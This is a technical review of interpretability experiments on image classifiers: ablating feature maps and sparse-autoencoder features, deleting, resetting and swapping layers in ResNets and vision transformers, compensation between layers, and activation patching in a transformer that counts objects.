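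The four maps in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these 4 of the 512 maps cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The network had to choose between "ski resort" and "not ski resort", which were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The removal therefore eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing.

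Bau and colleagues then removed larger sets of maps from the same layer:

| Maps removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Naming the scene among 365 (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 maps almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but hardly affected its overall accuracy. Keeping only those 20 maps lowered accuracy on the two-way choice by just 3.7 points, so they were nearly sufficient. Other scenes gave similar results. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important maps left two-way accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the maps on training pictures and measured the damage on new ones, so the results cannot be explained by choosing maps to fit the test pictures.

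The 2.1% figure is harder to interpret because, with 492 maps set to zero, some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from missing evidence. This objection applies less to the success on ski resorts, since the 20 remaining maps supported the right answer even in that state.

Maps important to many scene classes matched concepts better than maps important to one class or none. A snow detector, for example, might help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and snowfields. It would then have fairly low class selectivity even if it responded only to snow. Morcos and colleagues had noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so their results leave open how much detectors like this matter.

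Adversarial attacks provide separate evidence that these maps affect the classification. Such an attack makes tiny changes to a picture's pixels so that the network misclassifies it. When Bau and colleagues attacked a photograph of a ski resort so that the network called it a bedroom, activity fell in the maps for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the maps for beds, sofas and people's heads at places where the photograph showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the maps that changed most were those the ablations had identified as important to the original class and the false one.

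### Selectivity combined with activity

Selectivity may predict damage better when combined with how active a unit is. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, studied the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. For each target class, they sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how much more active the units were on that class than on others and how active they were on average. They then set one group at a time to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

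In all four networks, removing the group that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage. Removing other selective groups often had little effect, which may be why earlier studies found only a weak relationship between selectivity alone and damage. The most important layer depended on the class. In AlexNet, removing the most selective and active group from the third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For "junco", a small bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places and was largest when the group was removed from the layer just before the output.

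This is partly arithmetic, since setting a more active unit to zero is a larger change. Hayne and colleagues also measured selectivity as a difference in average activity rather than a ratio, so highly active units could score higher. Their result is good evidence about where zero ablation does damage, but weaker evidence that active units carry more of the relevant information.

They also trained probes on each group. Some groups responded much less to the target class than to other classes. Probes trained on these groups predicted the target class well, because a consistently low response is also informative, but removing the groups did not impair the network's recognition of that class.

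In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained smaller networks, with three convolutional layers, on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They concluded that a unit's activity, its selectivity and the effect of removing it were each insufficient on their own to establish its importance to the task.

### Removing units together

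Removing units in pairs can reveal backups that single removals miss. If D is the damage from a removal, the interaction between units A and B is

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

In the earlier example where the dog logit is 2·max(A, B), removing either unit alone leaves the logit unchanged and removing both lowers it by 6, so the interaction is +6. When the logit is 2·min(A, B), removing one unit or both lowers it by 6, so the interaction is −6. A positive interaction suggests that either unit can compensate for the loss of the other, and a negative one suggests that the units work only in combination.

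In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed single units and pairs from the 20-unit first hidden layer of a small digit classifier. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points. They report that removing pairs did more damage than the two single removals combined. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing. They interpret this as evidence that the units stored some of the same information.

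However, accuracy can show a positive interaction without any redundancy. Suppose "six" leads the next-best answer by 3 logits, and units A and B each independently add 2 to this lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays correct. Removing both makes the lead −1, so the answer changes. The interaction is zero in logits but positive in accuracy. Meyes and colleagues measured accuracy, so some of the extra damage they found could come from this threshold at a lead of zero.

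Removing units can also improve performance on some classes. When Meyes and colleagues removed two other units separately, accuracy on fives rose by 3.14 and 0.45 points. Removing both raised it by 5.16 points, more than the two separate gains combined, although accuracy on other digits fell. This suggests that training had traded some accuracy on fives for larger gains on other digits.

These experiments used a tiny, fully connected network, so they do not show how often feature maps interact. Testing every pair in a layer of 512 maps would take 130,816 separate removals, not counting larger groups or pairs in different layers. Bau and colleagues avoided testing every pair when they removed 20 maps from VGG-16, but they ranked the maps by their individual effects, so two maps that fully replaced each other could both rank near the bottom.

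Meyes and colleagues also removed groups of similar maps from each convolutional layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Removing 10% of a layer's maps did much more damage in two layers than in the rest. The paper's numbers for these layers, 33 and 46, seem to include normalisation steps and rectifiers. Under the usual software numbering, they are the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers. Removing even 25% of the maps in the 13th convolutional layer had little effect, so damage did not simply rise or fall with depth.

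This seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues' finding that removals in early layers did more damage. Part of the difference may come from the size of the removal. Early layers usually have fewer maps, so one map is a larger share of the layer. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it was 1 in 64 at the start but 1 in 512 at the end. Meyes and colleagues removed the same share of every layer. The two studies also used different networks and pictures, so they do not settle how importance varies with depth.

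The damage in VGG-19 was largely reversible. The researchers removed 25% of the maps in one of the two most important layers, then retrained only the layers after it. One pass through the training images brought top-five accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's top five guesses) back to within a percentage point of its original value. After repeated rounds of removal and retraining, only about 20% of the layer's maps remained, but accuracy stayed within four points of the original. A large drop immediately after an ablation therefore means that the later layers, as originally trained, relied on the removed maps. The remaining maps may still contain enough information for retrained later layers to use.

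### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation cannot tell us whether a network needs to develop selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network has already learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by controlling selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

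The average covers all the convolutional layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing it further to 0.12 returned accuracy to about its original level. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two points. A network similar to VGG-16 lost about one point of accuracy when its selectivity was cut tenfold.

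Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in the 18-layer ResNet. Even the smallest reward tested had a significant effect, and the largest reduced accuracy to about 25%. The researchers ruled out the possibility that units silent on most pictures had caused both the high selectivity scores and the poor accuracy.

Under the penalty, a network might also spread its class signals over combinations of units, so that no single unit looks selective. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so spreading alone could not explain the drop in single-unit selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so these layers kept class-selective directions even when their single units became less selective.

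These results are strong evidence that convolutional classifiers can work well with units much less selective than the ones they normally develop. They do not contradict the bed and ski-resort experiments, which test what a particular trained network depends on. A network trained under the penalty could recognise bedrooms by combining many weakly selective maps, while an ordinary AlexNet depends heavily on its bed detector.

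Selective units may be most useful at the start of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer ResNet as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last of the network's four main blocks.

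In the first three blocks of the fully trained network, removing the most selective maps first did less damage than removing maps at random, but in the last block it did more. The early-block result agrees with the weak or negative relationship between selectivity and damage that Morcos and colleagues found in early layers, and the change in the last block suggests that selectivity becomes more useful close to the classifier.

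Removing selective maps from the early and middle blocks did more damage in the first epochs than later, though the trend was unclear in the second block. Even in the first epochs, removing randomly chosen maps did more damage. The ablations therefore show that selective maps became less important as training went on, but not that they were ever the most important.

Ranadive and colleagues have better evidence from applying the selectivity penalty at different times. A strong penalty on the first three blocks clearly lowered final accuracy when applied from the start of training, but had little effect when it began after one epoch or later. They suggest that the network behaves almost linearly at first, so later layers can directly reuse crude class signals from earlier layers. In support, they found that activity in early and late layers was much more similar at the beginning of training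 than later. This does not establish the explanation, since a strong penalty at the start could also disrupt learning in other ways.

### Silencing learned features

A single map or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so silencing it removes its response to all of them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports such mixed responses in individual units of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Features found by a sparse autoencoder instead picked out single attributes, such as blonde hair or a water background.

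A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained on the activity of one layer of a larger network. It approximates each activity vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of a feature, which is zero or positive. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features at a time. To silence feature k, a researcher subtracts its contribution and runs the later layers on the result:

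x′ = x − f_k d_k

The intervention leaves the rest of x unchanged, including whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. Unlike silencing a neuron, it can change every number in a token.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP vision transformer. One feature responded to blue feathers. When they suppressed it in a photograph of a blue jay, the classification changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another model, DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. A patch-level classifier then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed.

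Both changes could be predicted from the features' apparent meanings, which makes them more informative than a simple fall in accuracy. But the researchers found the features by exploring pictures interactively and present only individual examples, so the success rate is unknown. They also intervened near the end of the network, where few layers remained to alter the effect.

It is also easy to misidentify what a feature responds to. Attention mixes information from the whole picture, so a feature can be active at one patch because of something elsewhere. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compared two ways of finding the patches responsible for a feature's activity. The study started from a blank picture, restored patches in each method's order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature became active again. Patches chosen by tracing the feature's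 activity back to the input reactivated it much faster than the patches where the feature was most active.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the picture regions linked to features in an aircraft classifier reduced the evidence for the classifier's answer more than blurring random regions did. This supports a link between the features and useful parts of the picture, but blurring pixels changes every layer and many features at once. According to the study, individual features are not necessarily clean or decisive causes of the classification.

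A further problem is that an SAE trained again from different random starting weights learns different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether this matters for ablation. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer, matched their features by the similarity of their directions, and silenced each feature and its match separately. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the resulting changes in the model's final output, the error is

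ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

where the sums run over the test pictures. Li counted two ablations as equivalent if ε was at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much would only just pass.

| Model and layer | Features in each SAE | Matched pairs with equivalent effects |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
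| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

SigLIP is another model trained on pictures and captions. Li used the 41% setting for DINOv2 to develop the test and the other three settings to evaluate it. When Li shuffled the matches among the learned features, no pair passed in any of those three, so the agreement was not due to chance.

Features with similar directions did not always have equivalent effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 most similar pairs failed the test. Two features can have almost the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. Comparing what the features added to the layer's activity was much more reliable, and predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each evaluation setting. Most failures therefore began at the layer where Li intervened, rather than in later layers.

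The later layers did matter for at least one pair, whose error was 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output. The disagreement persisted on a new set of pictures. Li measured changes in the models' output vectors, not class accuracy, so a pair that fails the test could still produce the same classification. Even so, a claim that a model depends on its "blue feathers" feature would be more convincing if silencing the matching feature from another SAE had the same effect.

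## Removing whole layers

Deleting a whole layer removes all its feature maps at once, which severely damages a network without residual connections. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 15-layer version of VGG on CIFAR-10. They gave every layer 128 feature maps so that the remaining layers would still fit together after a deletion. Deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance, which is about 10% with ten classes.

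They then deleted single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet with 54 residual blocks. Deleting a block leaves only its residual connection, which zero-ablates everything the block adds. Most deletions made no noticeable difference to the error rate, even without retraining. Deleting a downsampling block, which shrinks the width and height of the feature maps, did modest damage. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results, although its downsampling blocks mattered more.

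### Counting the paths

Veit and colleagues explain the difference by writing out a residual network as a collection of paths. With three blocks,

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

and substituting the first two lines into the third gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

At each block, the signal can go through the block's layers or around them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from y₀ to y₃. One path avoids all three blocks, three paths use one block, three use two, and one uses all three. Deleting block 2 removes the four paths that use it and leaves the other four. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting any one block leaves half of them. VGG has only one path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

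Deleting a block removes half the paths, but the effect on the output also depends on how much the block adds. If each block adds 0.1 times its input, then y₃ = 1.1³y₀ = 1.331y₀, and deleting one block lowers this to 1.21y₀, or 91% of the original. If each block adds twice its input, deleting one lowers y₃ from 27y₀ to 9y₀, or a third of the original.

Real blocks also contain rectifiers, so the paths are not fully separate. Block 3 receives the sum of everything before it, and applying f₃ to that sum generally differs from applying f₃ to each part and adding the results. Deleting block 1 therefore changes what block 3 computes, even along paths that skip block 1.

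### Deleting and reordering many blocks

When Veit and colleagues deleted more and more randomly chosen blocks, the error rose smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks missing, it was around 20%, compared with about 6% for a full network of this size. Deleting 10 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a mistake). Deleting 20 blocks caused a severe drop in performance.

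They also swapped random pairs of blocks, excluding downsampling blocks and pairs whose inputs differed in size. The error again rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original. Many blocks can therefore still do something useful with input from a depth they weren't trained on.

This gradual decline is typical of an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are averaged. Veit and colleagues argue that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble of its paths, and that the paths that matter are fairly short. In their 54-block network, over 95% of paths pass through between 19 and 35 blocks. But during training, the gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it. Nearly all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

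As a check, they trained another network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which gave an average path length of 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, so long paths seem unnecessary for training.

Deletion mostly destroys long paths. If d of n blocks are missing, the share of paths through k blocks that survive is

C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

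where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the 54-block network, this gives:

| Blocks on the path | 1 block deleted | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 11 | 80% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

After ten deletions, most of the important short paths are gone too, yet the network still classifies about 80% of pictures correctly. This suggests that counting paths leaves out something about what the blocks do. It doesn't refute the ensemble interpretation, because an ensemble can lose most of its members and still work.

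### Ensemble or step-by-step refinement?

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that all the blocks in a stage, the stretch between two downsampling steps, work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature and the later blocks improve it. A new level of representation begins only at the next stage.

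They object that the ensemble reading does not explain how a block can still work when deletions change its input. On their account, the next block still receives the features it needs, but in a less refined form. This also explains why swapping blocks within a stage does limited damage.

Both readings predict that deleting one block does little harm and that the error rises gradually as more blocks are deleted. Every block lies on exactly half the paths, so the path count gives no reason to expect one deletion to do more harm than another. The refinement account predicts more harm from deletions at the start of a stage, which is what Veit and colleagues found.

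Greff and colleagues also tested their account directly on a 50-layer ResNet. If a_k is a feature's value after block k and A is the value that the stage is converging on, refinement without systematic error requires

E[a_k − A] = 0

Across 5,000 ImageNet images, the average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage tended to underestimate. This is fairly weak evidence, because batch normalisation also pushes the average change towards zero. The true A is also unknown, and if the stage's final output is used in its place, the spread has to reach zero by the last block.

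*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) reports that early and late blocks behave differently. The researchers built two ResNets for CIFAR-10 without convolutional layers between stages. In both, the first few blocks changed the activity a lot, in some cases adding a vector twice as long as their input. Deleting these blocks was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had little effect. In the standard 110-layer ResNet, where extra convolutions between stages make some of these large changes, no single deletion had a drastic effect.

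They also measured whether each block moves the activity in a direction that lowers the loss. To first order, adding a small F(h) changes the loss by about F(h) · ∇L(h). This product was negative on average for every block, and the alignment was usually stronger in later blocks. This fits refinement, but a useful member of an ensemble would also lower the loss, so the result does not distinguish the two readings.

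Repeating a block is a better test, because if the last block performs a refinement step, running it again should refine the answer further, whereas the ensemble reading gives no reason to expect an improvement. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of the 110-layer ResNet an extra 20 times, scaling its output to stop the activity from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test pictures, where a small change in probability would flip the answer, rose from 43% to 53%. However, there were only about 51 such pictures, so the gain was roughly five pictures, and the loss on the test set increased.

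If the later blocks did exactly the same thing, they could share one set of weights. Sharing weights from the fifth block of each stage onwards worked badly on its own. When each repetition kept its own batch normalisation, the error was 6.62%, compared with 6.13% for the ordinary network, which has three times as many weights as the shared one. An ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights as the shared one had an error of 6.99%. Later blocks therefore seem to perform similar but not identical steps.

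Both readings can be partly right. The path expansion is simple algebra and holds for any residual network, whatever its blocks have learned. The refinement reading depends on what the blocks have learned, and the evidence supports it mainly for later blocks within a stage.

### Resetting layers to their initial weights

A layer can be essential to a network even if training it made little difference. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested whether trained networks need each layer's learned weights. They either reset a layer to its initial random weights or gave it newly drawn random weights, and left every other layer as trained. They call a layer critical if resetting it ruins accuracy and ambient if doing so makes almost no difference.

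In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. But giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. This suggests that the upper layers had learned to work with the particular random transformations they started with. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not reliably predict whether the layer was critical.

VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed a similar pattern, with critical layers near the input and ambient ones near the output. This is compatible with the finding that deleting any VGG layer reduces accuracy to chance, because a late layer can be necessary even if training it was unnecessary. A reset layer still applies its initial transformation, which the later layers were exposed to at the start of training, while a deleted layer passes on its input untransformed.

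ResNets had critical layers throughout the network, mostly in the first block of each stage. The other blocks usually tolerated both a reset and new random weights, probably because the residual connection carries most of the signal past them. The table gives the average error after resetting one block, excluding the first block of each stage.

| Network and pictures | Error before | Average error after one reset |
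|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% |

Resets did less damage in deeper networks and more on the harder task. Zhang and colleagues infer that a large network trained on an easy task leaves much of its capacity unused. They trained these ResNets without batch normalisation, which raised the error rates, but the pattern remained clear when they added it.

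Layers that are ambient individually are generally not ambient together. Resetting all of them at once gave poor accuracy, although the researchers could reset about half by choosing carefully, for example by taking every other block. We therefore cannot determine how many layers the network could do without by resetting them one at a time.

### Skipping and swapping layers in vision transformers

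Vision transformers also have residual connections, but some tolerate layer deletion far less well than ResNets. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of its input, then removed the layers with the smallest changes first. They used ImageNet and did no retraining. Because they selected layers this way, their results are closer to a best case than to random deletion.

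ViT-Base has 12 layers and an accuracy of 80.3%. Removing one layer lowered accuracy by 7 points, and removing four reduced it to 3.3%. DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture but a different training procedure, tolerated about twice as many removals. The largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, kept 98.4% of its original accuracy after ten were removed. Whether layers are dispensable therefore seems to depend on both depth and training, and residual connections alone are not enough.

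In DINOv2, removing ten whole layers did less damage than removing only the attention part or only the MLP part of ten layers. Removing the attention parts left 83.7% of the original accuracy, and removing the MLP parts left 89.5%. Viespoli and Nanni call this counterintuitive. One possible reason is that the remaining part of each layer still runs, but on input that the missing part has not prepared. The comparison is not exact, because each method ranked the layers separately and could choose different ones.

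Some of the damage came from a mismatch with the classifier rather than lost information. When Viespoli and Nanni trained a new final classifier for each of 12 other image datasets, DINOv2 kept a median of 98% of its accuracy with 40 of its 80 attention and MLP sublayers removed.

Swapping layers tests whether they do interchangeable work. Jacobs and colleagues found that vision transformers divide into a few groups of consecutive layers, or phases, within which activity changes little. In the base-sized DINOv2, replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, while using one from a different phase made accuracy collapse. The phases therefore resemble the stages of a ResNet, although no downsampling separates them.

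They then trained a copy of DINOv2 that used only two different layers, each repeated many times, to reproduce the original's activity at every depth. It recovered 96% of the accuracy that a linear classifier gets from the original model, and a version with three different layers recovered 98%. In smaller transformers, randomly skipping layers during training made the layers more alike and easier to replace with repeated ones.

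This is good evidence that repeated steps can approximate the original computation, but it does not show that the original works by repetition. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, argue that any series of small residual updates would produce the same groups of similar layers. They trained a single new layer to replace each group, and the resulting models, at half the depth, remained competitive with the originals on natural images. If one layer can replace a whole group, the similarity within the group is weak evidence for a repeated procedure.

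*One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that the copies made by Jacobs and colleagues still need several distinct layers and perform worse than the original. The model in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) uses one layer at every depth. Reusing the layer would make interventions easier to compare, because researchers can follow the same attention heads and neurons from one step to the next.

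### How skipping a layer changes later layers

Accuracy alone cannot tell us whether the later layers depended on the one that was skipped. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this dependence in language models. Write c_l = h_l − h_{l−1} for what layer l adds to the activity in a normal run, and c_l′ for what it adds after an earlier layer has been skipped. The relative change is

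‖c_l′ − c_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the change is 3/5, or 0.6. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all words and prompts, because some layers may rely on each other only occasionally.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later layers' contributions much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet the late layers were just as important for predicting the next word. They seem to adjust the prediction largely independently, and each contribution reaches the output through the residual connections. Skipping a late layer while processing earlier words barely affected the predictions for later words.

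*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the same test to protein sequence models and also found that skipping early layers usually changed later ones most. The measure would work equally well for a vision transformer or for blocks within one stage of a ResNet. In an image classifier, it could distinguish layers that prepare features for later layers from layers that mainly adjust the class scores.

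### Compensation after a removal

Later layers may also partly compensate for a removed layer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed factual sentences. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in the output when the layer's contribution is removed but all later layers keep their values from the normal run. The total effect also includes the later layers' response.

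For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though a removal should also disrupt the layers that follow. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the original answer than before. They call this the Hydra effect. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the favoured word, lowered it less after the removal. The model had been trained without dropout or skipped layers, so compensation does not depend on training with parts missing.

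If each layer adds its contribution directly to a logit, then

total change = direct effect + change in the later layers' contributions

A toy example shows why a total change of zero does not mean that a layer was unused. Suppose the dog logit is 4 + A + B, where A and B are the contributions of an earlier and a later layer. In the first network, both are always zero. In the second, A is 3 and B is a backup equal to ReLU(3 − A). In the third, A is 3 and B is a counterweight equal to −A. The table gives the dog logit under four conditions.

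| Network | Normal run | A removed | A removed, B held at its normal value | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unused | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B is a backup | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| B is a counterweight | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Removing A has no total effect in any of the three networks, even though A supplies 3 of the logit's 7 points in the normal run when B is a backup. When B is held at its normal value, removing A has a direct effect of −3 in both the backup and the counterweight networks. Removing both layers distinguishes these two networks, because the logit falls from 7 to 4 only when B is a backup.

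Compensation in real models is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual attention heads on a broad sample of training text and found compensation in many later layers of several models. This compensation was imperfect and noisy, and its amount varied between heads.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair comes from counterweights that are already active in the normal run. They varied the evidence carried by a few important neurons along the scale λ, where 1 is the normal value and 0 favours neither answer. Within the natural range, the contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

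E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative γ means the component opposes the earlier signal. For example, with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, it contributes −1 in the normal run and +0.5 when the signal is neutral. The component follows the same rule in both runs, even though the change looks like compensation.

Of the 81 later components the researchers tested across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the response at values in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), which is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. But the researchers chose these components because they promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so negative slopes may be less common elsewhere.

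Language models may be especially prone to this kind of compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs in five of seven model families. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Removing a layer would therefore also remove much of the correction that normally follows it. The paper cites work showing that layers in vision transformers tend to reinforce each other instead, so image models may compensate less in this way.

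Evidence of compensation in image classifiers is mostly indirect. DINOv2's tokens recover from small disturbances, which shows that later layers can correct an error, but a missing layer is a different kind of change. The joint resets by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with layers compensating for each other, but also with many small losses that together move images across the decision boundary. Veit and colleagues found that training a ResNet with randomly skipped blocks made it only slightly more resilient to deletion, so a ResNet's tolerance of deletion does not depend on such training. But they did not measure whether later blocks contributed more after a deletion.

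It would be fairly simple to test directly whether later layers compensate for a removed layer in a vision transformer. If the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, each layer's addition to the CLS token makes a separate contribution to every logit. Researchers could record these contributions, remove a layer, and check whether later layers now add more to the correct class. No one seems to have published this test for an image classifier. Without it, a harmless deletion could mean that the layer did little, that later layers compensated for its loss, or that the correct class had a large enough lead to stay ahead anyway.

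## Swapping activations between two images

Patching between two matched images can show which part of the image matters at a given layer, whereas deleting the layer cannot, because deletion removes everything the layer adds. If the images differ in a single object, a researcher can copy the activations at that object's position from one run into the other, repeat this at each layer, and find the depth at which the copy stops changing the answer. The answer depends on activations at the object's position until that depth, after which activations elsewhere are enough to keep it unchanged.

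### A transformer that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tried this on a 12-layer vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles. Each picture contained one to ten shapes, each exactly filling either one patch or three. The network learned to count them without error in both training and new pictures.

In the main example, the clean picture contains a square, A, and a rectangle, B, and the network answers 2. The corrupted picture lacks B, and the network answers 1. In six experiments, Huang and Chang copied the activations of three kinds of token in each direction between the pictures and tracked the difference between the logits for "2" and "1".

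| Tokens copied | Answer after copying from clean to corrupted | Answer after copying from corrupted to clean | Layers where this happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches at B's position | 2 instead of 1 | 1 instead of 2 | Early |
| Patch at A's position | 2 instead of 1 | 1 instead of 2 | Middle |
| CLS token | 2 instead of 1 | 1 instead of 2 | Final |

The architecture alone determines the results at either end of the network. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in B's patches, so copying those patches reproduces the other run exactly, while copying A or the CLS token changes nothing. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS token, so copying any patch has no effect. The experiments show at what depth the change happens and that A is involved in between.

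The result for A is surprising because A looks the same in both pictures, and copying its token does not change how many shapes either picture contains. Attention must have added something to A's token that depends on whether B is present, and later layers must use it.

This addition does not seem to be the exact total. In another test, the clean picture contained a rectangle and two squares, and the corrupted picture contained only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens at the eighth or ninth layer raised the answer from 1 to 2, but no layer gave the correct total of 3. With four shapes in the clean picture, copying the rectangle raised the answer to 2, and copying it together with one of the squares raised it to 3 at the seventh and eighth layers. Copying the rectangle and two squares never produced a 4. Each token may therefore carry only a rough or partial signal about the total.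 However, the unchanged tokens still came from a picture with fewer shapes, and their opposing influence could by itself produce answers in between.

Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. All of these results come from one trained network, so the exact layers could differ in another.

### Readable information and used information

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. At early layers, the probes did poorly on every kind of token. In the middle layers, accuracy on the CLS token rose above 90%, but copying that token did not yet change the answer. Copying object patches could change the answer at these layers, although the probes were much less accurate on them. In the final layers, accuracy on object patches also rose above 90%, but copying them had no effect.

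The object patches in late layers contain the count, but attention no longer carries it into the CLS token in a way that affects the answer.

Swapping the CLS token in the middle layers probably fails to change the answer because most of the evidence arrives later. Suppose the token holds 1 unit of evidence for "two" at layer 6, and later layers add 4 more units from the patches. A probe at layer 6 can predict the answer perfectly from that 1 unit. But if the token is copied into a run on the one-shape picture, later layers add 4 units for "one", and the answer stays "one".

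The middle-layer object patches show the opposite mismatch, partly because the probe's test is stricter. The probe must identify the exact count, from one to ten, using one token, while patching only has to push the answer from one count to another, for which a vague signal such as "there are other shapes" might be enough. A linear probe can also miss a count that the token stores in a nonlinear form. Poor probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Huang and Chang describe their account of how attention moves the count as preliminary.

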